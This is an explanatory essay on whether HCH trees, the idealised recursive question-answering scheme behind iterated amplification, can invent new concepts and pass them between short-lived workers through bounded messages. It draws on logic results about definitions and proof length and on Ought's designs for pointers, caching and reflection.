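# Whether HCH trees can invent new concepts and share them through bounded messages

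## What is an HCH tree, and when would it need a new concept?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering hard questions with a very large number of people who each think for a short time. One person receives a question, may pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, and writes an answer when the replies come back. The copies may do the same, so the process forms a tree with the original question at the top. HCH comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Researchers use it to reason about systems meant for problems that no single person could solve or check.

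Some questions are easy to divide among people. A comparison of two transit plans, for example, splits into costs, routes and risks. Other questions seem hard to divide until somebody has a new idea. It is not obvious where in the tree that idea would come from, or how a person who exists for an hour would pass it to the next person.

### The definition

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagined a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

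The definition is circular, and Richard Kennaway asked in a comment on the post where the recursion stops. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the recursion never ends and nobody does any work. Vaniver replied that Hugh should answer what he can and split only what he can't. Kennaway added that this requires each question passed down to be smaller than the one it came from, in some ordering that has a bottom. Christiano agreed that the definition does not pick out a single process without such a condition. Many patterns of answers, some of them bad, would be consistent with it.

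Rafael Harth added that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the human and the time each human has to think. That time is the worker's lifetime, where a worker is one short-lived person or model in the tree. Time spent waiting for a reply doesn't count, so a question at the top can use any amount of labour below it, even though no worker thinks for longer than the limit.

Vaniver also gave an example of a tree at work. A worker receives a mathematical conjecture. She cannot prove it, but she can see that it would follow from three lemmas (smaller statements that serve as steps), A, B and C. She sends each to a separate copy of herself. The copy who gets A cannot prove it directly either, so she sends out three lemmas of her own, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who gets Aa sees how to prove it and writes the proof. The worker on A gets back a proof, a disproof or an "undecided" for each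 of her three lemmas, and either writes a conclusion about A or asks for something else. A worker who makes no progress can report that.

Messages in this tree travel only up and down. Vaniver pointed out that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because the lemma was useful in many places and no branch could see that another had already proved it.

*Danus* (2026) describes a mathematics system in which a main agent assigns tasks to three to nine AI workers, each typically working on one claim, such as a lemma or a counterexample. The worker revises its claim until a verifier with no memory of earlier submissions accepts it. The claim then joins a shared graph of facts. This is not HCH, since the workers are few and share a store of results, but it shows that separate workers can do mathematics when given lemmas, provided somebody can state the lemmas.

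### Lifetimes, messages and pointers

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives each worker 15 minutes, while Christiano often uses a day. When that time is up, the worker ends and only what it wrote remains. It can leave notes for the next worker, but only if it has time to write them and the next worker has time to read them. Every question and answer is therefore a bounded message, short enough for one worker to read in the time it has.

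In weak HCH, workers can exchange only plain questions and answers. Ought gives the example of sorting a list with a million entries, which fails because the first worker could not read the whole question. Strong HCH adds pointers, which are short references to a larger text, data structure or earlier worker. The receiver can open a pointer piece by piece or pass it along unopened. Strong HCH also lets a worker send a follow-up question to a copy that has already answered one. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH as also having a shared external memory.

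In theory, strong HCH is far more powerful than weak HCH. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* matches training towards weak HCH with the complexity class EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and training towards strong HCH with R, the problems a computer can solve at all. But these results describe what a tree can compute if its workers do the right things. A strong tree could run a program that discovers calculus if its workers had such a program. The results don't show whether a person with 15 minutes and a page of notes would do anything like that. The factored cognition hypothesis is a bet that they would, since it holds that hard thinking can be split into small, mostly independent tasks for separate workers.

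### Why a process nobody can run matters

HCH matters because a certain way of training AI would lead to it if the training could go on forever, even though nobody can build an infinite tree of people.

The method alternates two steps. In amplification, a worker answers a question with the help of many copies of a weaker question-answering system. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) gives an example in which a weak system answers "I don't know" when asked whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can still work out the answer by asking the same system how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then concluding that sugar is about six times more soluble. The second step, distillation, trains a fast model to give the answers that this slow combination would give. The new model then replaces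 the weak system, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. The question of where an item is after 2k shuffles can be split into where it is after k, and where an item starting from there is after another k. The model began by answering at random, learned the easy cases, and used those to reach harder ones. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it used tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. The experiment doesn't test whether a tree can invent new concepts, because a hand-written algorithm supplied every split, and "where is it after k shuffles?" needs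 no word that the original question lacked. The paper also says that its results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that if the two steps are repeated indefinitely, a model trained to imitate the amplified system approaches a fixed point, where amplifying it changes nothing. This fixed point is HCH, and reaching it would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Christiano reached nearly the same result by unrolling every round of amplification, which leaves a huge but simply described computation made up only of one person's short bursts of thought. So if no arrangement of copies of that person can do a task together, no amount of amplification will produce a system that can.

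This is why the limits of the tree came to matter to people who never meant to build one. Hubinger described the worry that if trees of humans cannot reproduce intuitive flashes of insight, and hard tasks need them, the method will not be competitive. According to Zhu's FAQ, people often misunderstand how HCH relates to the trained agents. A distilled model need not think like a tree, and the resemblance is closest during the amplification step, when copies divide up a task. A failure of the tree therefore limits what the training signal can teach, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside any given model.

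### Where the lemma tree stalls

In Vaniver's tree, the worker at the top knows which lemmas she would like to have. That is a large assumption, because a lemma is a sentence, and she can ask for it only if she has the words, or at least some reason to put the words she has in that order.

A domino puzzle illustrates the gap. An n-by-n grid, where n is even, has two opposite corners removed, and the problem is whether dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can cover the rest without overlapping. A worker can split this into cases according to where the first domino goes, and for a small grid the tree will eventually finish. But splitting into cases never finishes for all even n, because there are infinitely many grids. The well-known short proof colours the squares alternately black and white. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the two missing corners are the same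 colour, so the remaining squares include more of one colour than the other and dominoes can't cover them all.

Once somebody has coloured the grid, the lemmas are easy to ask for, and copies with 15 minutes each could prove them. Before that, no worker can ask for a proof that "every domino covers one black and one white square", because the grid has no black or white squares. She could express the same lemma in the old vocabulary by referring to squares whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, but she would have no reason to single out that sum.

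The natural reply is that workers can also delegate the search for an approach. Zhu's FAQ divides progress on a mathematical problem into thinking up angles of attack and trying each one. It then divides thinking up angles into examining the problem's features and checking whether one has solved anything similar. This probably covers a lot of ordinary mathematics, but it covers less when no worker yet recognises the useful feature, as when nobody has thought of colouring the grid.

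### The general relativity textbook

The colouring trick fits in a sentence, so it understates the difficulty. *Capability amplification* gives a much harder case, which Christiano raised against his own proposal. It imagines a tree that must produce a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each worker lives for one day and has never learned calculus, and the theory's equations are written in an advanced form of calculus.

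In the most natural plans, at least one worker comes to understand general relativity and then writes the book, or at least supervises the writing. But there may be nothing one could show a worker in a single day that would leave them understanding the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread over a great many workers, none of whom understands the theory alone, and they would still somehow have to compose individual sentences that explain it correctly to a reader. Christiano said this "sounds like a hard problem".

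He called such trouble an obstruction, meaning a division of all possible systems into a weaker and a stronger group such that amplification never raises a member of the weaker group to the level of the stronger. He could prove that one exists in an artificial model. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to consult the rule is to read the person a string at one bit per second. If the whole procedure lasts N seconds, it cannot reveal the value assigned to a string of N + 1 bits, even though the person's brain contains it. The proof does not carry over to calculus, because a scientific concept has structure, which can sometimes be taken apart and written down.

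Christiano wrote that "the most interesting obstruction" in experiments with real people, who might each have an hour, was concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand alone. He added that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly don't address this. An ordinary research team copes because some members spend years learning the subject, which no one in a tree of one-day workers can do.

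Christiano was nonetheless fairly hopeful. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each worker had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and said that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion workers and does about three million years of thinking, but no worker has more than a day's experience of the job. Cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day would look like at each level. Christiano did not answer in that thread. Zhu considered how workers without calculus might design a rocket and supposed that the knowledge would build up in shared memory, which the workers would tend like ants in a colony, but was unsure of the details.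 Christiano also described to Eliezer Yudkowsky people who live for a day and route one another's phone numbers without seeing the whole. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubted that this would produce any understanding.

### Finding, passing on and using

To write the textbook, the tree would have to find concepts that no worker starts with, pass them on as text, and let later workers use them without rebuilding the understanding behind them. It could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so much of the disagreement about HCH is easier to follow when they are considered separately.

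A tree should count as having found a concept when its workers began without it, nobody outside supplied it, and its definition lets them split a problem on which they had been stuck. Coining a term is not enough, because a worker can easily define a hundred terms ("call a square lucky if its row number is prime") and nearly all will be useless. The first condition is hard to check when the workers are language models, since a model trained on a calculus textbook may be reproducing a concept from it.

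A concept is passed on successfully if a fresh worker who sees only the text can apply it correctly to cases the text does not mention, and has some of its lifetime left afterwards. A one-line definition may still fail if it relies on forty other terms that the worker must look up first. Pointers might help by letting a worker open only the entries it needs.

Whether later workers can use the concept without rebuilding it is mostly a question of how much work the written definition saves them. Suppose the tree took a million worker-days to arrive at the idea of curved spacetime. If a worker drafting the chapter on planetary orbits can read for an hour, rely on a few stated facts about curvature and get the orbits right, the text has saved nearly all of that effort. If she has to launch a subtree that repeats most of the million days before she can use the term with confidence, the text has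 saved almost none of it, even though the definition reached her intact.

One unusually capable worker might also find the concept alone and explain it in writing well enough for everyone else to use it. The tree would still produce the textbook, but dividing the labour would not have helped find the concept.

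## What does a definition give to a worker who did not invent it?

A worker who receives the colouring in the domino puzzle can finish a problem she would otherwise be stuck on, even though workers could have described the black squares in their old vocabulary. The conditions that logicians place on definitions are a useful starting point for explaining what she gains.

### Eliminability and conservativeness

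A definition can add one new term to a language, such as the vocabulary a worker starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out the traditional account, on which such a definition must meet two conditions.

Eliminability means that every statement containing the new term is provably equivalent to some statement in the old vocabulary. A worker can find that statement by unfolding, which means replacing the term with its definition until only the old vocabulary is left. Conservativeness means that any statement in the old vocabulary that can be proved with the definition can also be proved without it. This is required because deciding what a word means should not establish new facts about the world.

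Careless definitions can break these conditions. Suppose a worker defines a number as "good" if it is greater than y and less than 10, but never says what y is. A reader may put any number in place of y, so she can use 3 to prove that 5 is good and 7 to prove that it isn't. From that contradiction she can prove anything. A definition that names an object needs an extra check, because the object may not exist. There is no largest prime, so a worker who writes "Let q be the largest prime number" and reasons about q will soon prove falsehoods. In ordinary logic, a name is safe once somebody has proved that exactly one thing fits the description.

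This helps a tree because a worker who receives a definition from a stranger she cannot question needs to check only its form and perhaps one short proof before accepting it. A lemma from the same stranger might be false, but a definition that passes these checks is at worst useless, like the "lucky" squares with prime row numbers.

Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to derive mathematics from logic in *Principia Mathematica*, called their definitions "typographical conveniences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this as a general account of definitions. If "x is G" means that x lies between 3 and 10, every sentence about G can be rewritten without G, but the language has still gained a predicate. Whitehead and Russell did not quite believe their own description either, since they also wrote that a definition can analyse a common idea and so "express a notable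 advance", as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Definitions* records.

### A short message that unfolds to a million steps

Most simply, a definition gives a worker less to read. Let f1 be some basic operation on numbers. Let f2 mean "apply f1 twice", let f3 mean "apply f2 twice", and so on up to f21. The whole list takes 21 lines. Written out in terms of f1, f2 is 2 applications, f3 is 4, and f21 is 2^20, or 1,048,576. A worker who read five applications a second would need about 58 hours to read f21 in that form, which is more than two of Christiano's one-day lifetimes. She can read the 21 lines in a minute or two.

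A short message doesn't always save work, though. Suppose f1 adds 3 and a worker has to find f21(10). She can ask one copy for f20(10) and another for f20 of the reply. Each copy can split its question the same way, but unless someone finds a shortcut, the tree will perform all 1,048,576 additions. If the message also includes the fact that whenever one of these operations adds n, the next adds 2n, the worker can double 3 twenty times, find that f21 adds 3,145,728, and answer 3,145,738 without consulting anyone.

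That fact follows from the definitions, but somebody had to notice it and write it down. It is a rule of use, a basic fact about a defined term that lets people reason with the term without returning to the definition. Some operations may have no such rule. If f1 scrambled its input irregularly enough, the 21 lines would shorten what people have to write but would have very little other use.

Real mathematics is full of definitions stacked like this. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in the proof-checking language Lean. They measured the length of each entry in tokens (roughly words and symbols), first as written and then after replacing every reference to another definition, lemma or theorem until only basic terms remained. The typical written length stayed at about 50 to 120 tokens, even for entries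 resting on hundreds of layers of earlier ones, while the unfolded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest unfolded entry came to about 10^104 basic terms, and one entry written in seven tokens came to 10^48. Nobody could read these in full, so people who build on them must be relying on the layers below.

Aksenov and colleagues also proved a limit on how much definitions can shorten arbitrary strings of symbols. Even if the number of new words of each length grows polynomially, some strings will shrink by no more than a constant factor. These strings are much like the random rule in Christiano's artificial obstruction, which had no pattern that could be used to write a short message. A short definition of curved spacetime may be possible for a tree only because gravity has a lot of structure.

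### Boolos's curious inference

"Black square" and f21 can both be replaced by words the workers already had. In "A Curious Inference" (1987), George Boolos found a problem where the helpful concept cannot be. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, explains the example and checks it with Isabelle, a proof-checking program.

There is an object 1, an operation s, an operation f on two objects, and a property D. The premises are:

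- f(n, 1) = s(1)
- f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- 1 has D
- if x has D, then s(x) has D

If 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))), the conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The easiest reading of s is "add one". Then f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos. The number f(5, 5) is far larger.

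The obvious proof is to write f(5, 5) as a long string of s's in front of a 1, then start from the fact that 1 has D and apply the last premise once for every s. Each step is trivial, but there are far too many of them. Boolos proved that every derivation of the conclusion in a standard system of first-order logic, which allows generalizations about all objects but not about all sets or properties, has at least f(4, 4) symbols. That is too many for "any actual or conceivable creature or device" to write down. The system he used, from a textbook by Mates, already allows lemmas to be proved and reused, so adding lemmas in the old vocabulary doesn't shorten the proof enough.

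The short proof uses two definitions. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and also contains s(x) whenever it contains x. N is the set of all objects that belong to every inductive set. The argument below roughly follows Ketland's arrangement.

1. By the last two premises, the objects with D form an inductive set. So everything in N has D.
2. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, s(1) and so on up to 5.
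3. If y is in N, so is f(1, y). This holds for y = 1, because f(1, 1) is s(1). Each time y goes up by one step, f(1, y) goes up by two, so it stays in N.
4. Suppose that f(n, y) is in N whenever y is. Then the same holds for s(n). The first value, f(s(n), 1), is s(1), which is in N. Each later value comes from applying f(n, ·) to the value before it, and by assumption that never leads out of N.
5. So f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. In particular f(5, 5) is in N, and therefore it has D.

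The argument doesn't require calculating f(5, 5). Boolos's sketch of it takes less than a page, and a fully formal version would take a few pages. Ketland divides the argument into fourteen lemmas, each of which Isabelle verifies quickly.

The definition of N is more than an abbreviation, because it refers to every inductive set. First-order logic can't express "every set", so "belongs to N" can't be rewritten as a statement about only 1, s, f and D. The proof depends on the comprehension principle of second-order logic: for any condition one can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Writing out the definition of N each time would still leave the proof fairly short, because most of the saving comes from being able to talk about sets. First-order logic can in principle prove the same conclusion, so the new concept only made the proof short enough to write down.

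People in an HCH tree can already say "every set that contains 1", so Boolos's theorem doesn't limit them. It would matter more for a tree whose questions had to fit a fixed template, as they did in the toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues. For human workers, the example mainly shows how much two lines of definition can help.

It also offers a rare test of what happens when the receiver gets a definition and nothing else. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs on their own. These provers could handle statements about sets and properties but could not solve the problem unaided. The researchers then added two definitions by hand. One was "inductive", and the other amounted to "f(x, y) belongs to N". With these, the best prover, E, found a proof in 13.8 seconds and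 derived on its own the lemmas that Boolos had supplied. When the two definitions were merged into one, it took 0.3 seconds.

So a receiver can sometimes recover the rules of use from the definition alone. But the provers had a lot of help from people, who had picked out two relevant definitions, one built around the operation f that caused the trouble, and attached them to the problem. The provers did not have to choose these definitions from a list of a hundred.

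### How much lemmas shorten proofs

Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that any first-order proof that uses lemmas can be converted into one that doesn't. This result is called cut elimination, because "cut" is the rule that lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. So lemmas, like definitions, are dispensable in principle, and the question is again how much longer proofs become without them.

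*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) has an example that closely matches f1 to f21. The task is essentially to prove that a property holds of 2^n, given that it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. A proof without lemmas has to use the "next number" premise 2^n times. With lemmas, one can first prove that the property passes from x to x + 2, then to x + 4, then to x + 8, using the previous lemma twice each time. The number of steps then grows only in proportion to n.

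Other cases are worse. The pigeonhole principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* reports that proofs of this principle in propositional logic grow polynomially with the number of holes if lemmas are available, and exponentially if they are not. For first-order logic, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that no fixed stack of exponentials limits the growth when lemmas are removed. Kurt Gödel had noticed a stronger effect in 1936 in systems of arithmetic that also cover sets, sets of sets and so on. According to Ketland, for any computable function, however fast it grows, moving up one level in this series shortens infinitely many proofs by more than that function allows.

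These are worst cases, and everyday mathematics looks different. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib and found that 74% of the lemmas stated inside a proof were used exactly once. A lemma used once saves no length, because its proof could move to the place that needs it. Reusing repeated pieces could halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs. But a few proofs would grow by a factor of between 2^300 and 2^450 without their lemmas. Aksenov and colleagues saw much more compression, probably because they unfolded the whole library, while Aryal looked mainly at lemmas inside individual proofs.

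Even a lemma used only once could be valuable to a tree, because one worker can prove it without seeing the rest of the argument and another can use it without seeing its proof. More broadly, Avigad (2017) argues in *Modularity in mathematics* that it is useful to see mathematical knowledge as modular, made up of parts with limited interactions. For workers with short lifetimes, limiting those interactions may matter as much as limiting total length.

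### What has to be in the message

A worker who didn't invent a concept therefore needs its definition, its rules of use, and some sense of when it applies. Prime numbers make a convenient test when paired with a question that doesn't mention them: are there positive whole numbers a and b for which 12^a = 18^b? Workers could try pairs of exponents forever without settling it.

Suppose the message contains only the definition of a prime as a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The worker can now work out that 97 is prime and that 91, which is 7 × 13, is not. The message has conveyed the definition successfully, if the test is whether she can apply the term to cases the message doesn't mention. But the definition hardly helps her answer the question about 12 and 18.

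The message could also include one rule for using the definition: every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. Since 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, 12^a contains 2a twos and a threes. Since 18 is 2 × 3 × 3, 18^b contains b twos and 2b threes. If the two powers are equal, b must be 2a and a must be 2b, which is impossible for positive numbers. The worker can do this in a few minutes without helpers. She doesn't need to know the proof that factorisation is unique, but she does have to trust whoever sent the rule or have a pointer to a proof that others have checked.

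A rule for using a concept is sometimes more useful than its definition. Set theorists define the ordered pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. People need pairs to follow the rule that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members are equal and their second members are equal. The definition is there to guarantee that rule, and any other definition that did so would serve as well. As a by-product, this one also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is no part of the ordinary idea. A worker who received only the definition could derive the rule and the by-product with equal certainty, but she could not tell from the text which to rely on.

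Rules of use may also help with the limits of working memory. In *Draft/WIP*, an informal LessWrong post, Raemon suggested that a new concept at first takes up one slot in working memory for each of its parts, and fits into a single slot only after some practice. He presented this as a hypothesis and offered no experiments. If it is right, a worker with 15 minutes may never learn to treat the concept as one thing, and a few ready-made rules would spare her from keeping all the parts in mind.

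The worker also needs a sense of when the concept applies. The question about 12 and 18 doesn't contain the word "prime", so a worker could know the definition and the factorisation rule and still not think of using them. A sender can easily solve part of this problem by adding a cue such as "try prime factors when a question is about products, powers or divisibility", which would have been enough here. Benzmüller and colleagues proposed a similar cue for problems like Boolos's, which is to introduce the matching notion of an inductive set when a problem contains a function that is defined step by step.

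In a tree, a worker who sees that a question calls for prime factors can attach the definition and the rule when she passes the question down, as the researchers did for the provers. Her helpers then don't need to recognise that the concept applies, so one worker on each branch who does may be enough. Each helper is also a copy of her, with the same education and habits, so a hint that would have worked on her before she had the idea has a good chance of working on the helper. Even authors writing for strangers often succeed with a short explanation, though the encyclopedia calls it "a large mystery" how people go from a brief dictionary entry to using a word in endlessly many sentences.

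But a cue can list only the uses that somebody has already thought of. A commenter on Raemon's post also used prime numbers as an example. He wrote that the definition is easy to understand but doesn't show why anyone would care about primes. Someone who has also learned a few facts about primes and played with them for a while might think of multiplying two very large ones to make a kind of digital signature, because the product would be almost impossible for others to factor. A sender who knew primes only from puzzles about powers would not have listed "signatures" as a use. The receiver would have to make that connection herself, and she might need more time with the concept than her lifetime allows.

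Making written language more exact may also remove something useful. In *The design of mathematical language*, Avigad (2023) argues that formal languages fail to account for features of ordinary mathematical writing that are essential to communication and inference. A tree that reduced every message to formal definitions and theorems, perhaps to make checking easier, could lose the informal remarks that help a reader decide what to try.

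Writing down what should happen to a concept in a new setting is harder still. Consider numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Among these, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of the four factors splits further except in trivial ways. So 2 still fits the school definition of a prime, but factorisation is no longer unique. The number 2 also divides the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 without dividing either of them, which never happens with a prime among the ordinary whole numbers. For those numbers, "does not split further" and "divides a product only if it divides one of the factors" pick out the same primes, and a sender could put both in her message. Mathematicians eventually kept the word "prime" for the second property, because it is the one that makes factorisation unique. A worker who had met only ordinary numbers would have had little reason to tell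 her successors which property to keep.

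## How would a new definition travel from one part of the tree to another?

Suppose a worker thinks of colouring the squares and writes a clear message that gives the definition, a rule of use and a cue. In a plain tree, only the worker who asked her the question will read that message. Anyone else who could use the colouring has to get it from that reader, directly or through others.

Suppose the question at the top of the tree concerns a book of board puzzles. One branch is working on the dominoes. Several levels down another branch, a worker is stuck on whether a chess knight can visit every square of a 5-by-5 board once and finish where it started. The colouring settles this too. Every knight's move goes from one colour to the other, so a closed tour needs the same number of squares of each colour, and 25 is odd. The worker could finish in minutes if she knew about the colouring.

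### Through a common ancestor

The colouring has to pass up to the first worker who has both branches below her, then down the other branch. Even the upward part is doubtful. The domino worker was asked whether dominoes can cover the grid, and "no, and here is the proof" answers that completely. Her parent needs the "no" for her own answer and has little reason to mention how anyone got it.

If the colouring reaches the common ancestor, she may not know that anybody needs it, because she asked about a chapter of puzzles and somebody three levels below her wrote the question about the knight. She would have to send the colouring down on the chance that it helps, and every worker on the way would have to do the same. If she sent out all the chapters at once, the knight branch may already have reported failure by the time she gets the colouring, and she will then have to ask it again.

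In the ten-level tree that cousin_it asked Christiano about, 17 workers must repeat a definition for it to get from one worker at the bottom to another at the bottom of a different main branch. Eight of them are on the way up, one is at the top, and eight are on the way down. If each has a 90% chance of repeating it, independently of the others, the definition arrives about one time in six. If each has a 50% chance, it arrives on average once in 131,072 attempts.

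The workers are copies of one person, so their choices are correlated. If she usually reports methods along with results, the whole chain will probably do it. But a worker with ten helpers who each report one new term has ten terms to pass on, her parent has a hundred, and the next worker up has a thousand. Somebody has to drop most of them, usually without knowing which ones a distant branch could use.

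### Repeating the definition or pointing to it

Once an ancestor decides that a definition is worth having, she can put it in every question she asks. This works for only a handful of definitions, because a worker who reads 250 words a minute can read only 3,750 words in her 15-minute lifetime. Reading 37 definitions of a hundred words each would leave her almost no time for the question.

A pointer takes up almost no room in a message. Ought implements pointers with nested messages, in which a worker puts square brackets around part of a question. If one worker writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next sees only a request for #1 times #2, unless she opens the pointers. A question about a knight could include a pointer to a whole glossary in the same way.

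Workers could search even a large glossary. A worker with a pointer to 10,000 entries can split them among ten helpers, each of whom splits their share among ten more, and so on until a thousand workers each read ten entries and judge whether any is relevant to the knight. Judging whether a colouring might help is much easier than thinking of one, and the whole search takes 1,111 workers.

The pointer makes the message smaller, but someone still has to deliver it. If the domino branch adds the colouring after the knight worker's parent has sent her the glossary, this creates a new glossary with a new pointer, and hers still leads to the old one.

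Ought prefers pointers that work this way because they keep each worker's job easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a worker could affect distant parts of the tree without going through her parent, it would be less clear what she should do. The shared memory in Zhu's description of strong HCH would get the colouring to everybody at once, but it would also make every worker responsible for readers whose questions she has never seen.

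### Running the other branch again

A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argued that a tree needs sideways links when what workers learn in one branch should change how workers search another. The commenter's example was a program that searches through possible moves in a game, with each worker looking at one position and passing the next positions to helpers. Messages up and down the tree are enough if nothing learned in one branch would help in another.

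Christiano replied that a worker can get the same effect by rerunning the entire other branch as part of her own work ("just unroll the computation"). No definition has to travel, because the workers below her derive it again when she needs it.

Suppose each worker asks ten subquestions and finding the colouring takes a subtree of four levels, or 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 workers. If a thousand workers elsewhere need the result and each reruns the subtree, that takes about 1.1 million workers in total. The number of workers multiplies when concepts build on one another. If finding a second concept requires using the first a thousand times, finding it once takes about 1.1 million workers, and finding it again in each of a thousand places takes about 1.1 billion.

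Christiano accepts this waste because nobody is supposed to run the full tree. In the training method, only a few workers operate at a time, and a trained model stands in for everything below them. Once the model has learned to answer the right question with "colour the squares", getting that answer takes one call, however many workers the subtree would have contained. He said an inefficient tree may need more rounds of amplification, but he expected training speed to depend mostly on how quickly the model can learn new things.

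This is a good answer to the complaint about wasted work. It also means the idea would spread through the model's training and not through any message, so the model must have learned it in an earlier round. For a tree that people or AI systems actually run, a thousandfold waste is usually impractical, which is one reason to give the workers a shared store of results, as *Danus* does.

Rerunning a branch also requires knowing which question to put at the top of it, and the knight worker has never heard of the domino branch. She could ask a helper what features of a board might show that a route is impossible, and hope that this leads to the colouring. If her question came with a pointer to her ancestors' questions, she could work down from those and rerun the neighbouring branches, but this would take much more computation. An ancestor who knew about both branches could tell her exactly what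 to ask, but could just as easily send her the colouring itself.

The reruns may also disagree with one another. One branch might call the top-left corner black and another white. Each would reason correctly, but a worker who combined one branch's claim that "both missing corners are black" with the other's count of black squares could reach a false conclusion. In the idealised tree, identical copies given identical questions would make the same choice, but real people, or copies given differently worded questions, might not.

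### Saving answers

Caching reduces both computation and disagreement. The system stores every reply and reuses it when another worker asks the same question. The thousand reruns then take 1,111 workers and 999 lookups, and everyone's top-left corner is the same colour. Because a worker could have received the same reply without the cache, she can still concentrate on helping her own parent, which is harder with a shared notebook. Ought leaves caching out of its account of what a tree can do in theory, since it only removes redundant work.

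Pointers make caching more effective. When a worker has to find the length of list #1, the steps she chooses before opening the pointer don't depend on what the list contains, so the system can reuse them for every list.

But a simple cache matches only identical questions, so it wouldn't connect the domino question to the knight question. Ought suggests that machine learning might recognise when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. That wouldn't be enough here, because the two questions mean different things and share only a method of solution. Matching them would already require a good part of the conceptual work. The cache would be more useful if both branches first asked something general, such as "What are some ways to show that a board puzzle has no solution?"

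### Asking the inventor, editing and looking around

In strong HCH, if the knight worker had a pointer to the worker who invented the colouring, she could also ask her whether the method works for pieces that jump. In the idealised tree, the inventor would pick up where she left off, with the idea still fresh in her mind.

Nobody can restore a real person to the state she was in an hour ago, so Ought proposes to give the follow-up to a different worker. That worker reads the inventor's workspace, which is the page that holds her question, her notes and the replies she received, but doesn't learn anything the inventor understood and didn't write down.

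The same problem can arise between asking a question and getting the reply. Ought considers several ways to handle the time a worker spends waiting for helpers. It prefers to have one worker stop after asking a subquestion and another take over when the answer arrives. So the worker who wanted a new idea may not be the one who receives it. Her notes have to explain why she wanted it, or her replacement may not recognize a strange remark about black and white squares as what she was hoping for.

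Workers could instead edit one another's workspaces. Ought describes a system in which workspaces stay open after producing an answer, and each new worker makes one small improvement to whichever workspace she receives. When an answer changes, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale, meaning somebody should look at it again. It does the same to the helper's workspace when the parent rewrites a question.

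This solves the timing problem. If the domino branch finds the colouring after the knight branch has given up, the common ancestor's workspace becomes stale, and whoever works on it next can add the colouring to the questions further down. The definition still has to go through the ancestor, and a worker there has to think it worth repeating. The system also needs a rule for choosing which workspace to improve next, since no worker sees them all. Ought thinks that cycling through them repeatedly may be good enough in theory, though the choice could greatly affect how quickly the method works in practice.

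Ought's most direct way for a worker to look into other branches is a command called "reflect", which turns the tree of workspaces into a data structure that helpers can examine. If the structure includes the worker's ancestors, it would also show the replies they have already received from other branches. The knight worker could then start a search for anything about boards, and she might find the colouring even though nobody had thought to send it to her. This seems the most promising of Ought's mechanisms for spreading concepts, because the person with the problem does the looking. But Ought warns that understanding a huge computation in small pieces may be as hard as any other problem for the tree, so a tree might need to be good at distributed thinking before it could use reflection to get better at it.

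### Why keep messages short?

Many of these difficulties would be less serious if workers could send long explanations to anyone. A worker's lifetime limits how long an explanation can be, but designers have reasons to set a tighter limit.

Short messages are easier to automate. Ought wants to limit what a worker sees at once to a fixed size, so that she can face only finitely many situations and one could in principle write down what she does in each. The limit also makes the same situations come up more often, so the cache saves more work and a model that imitates her has less to learn.

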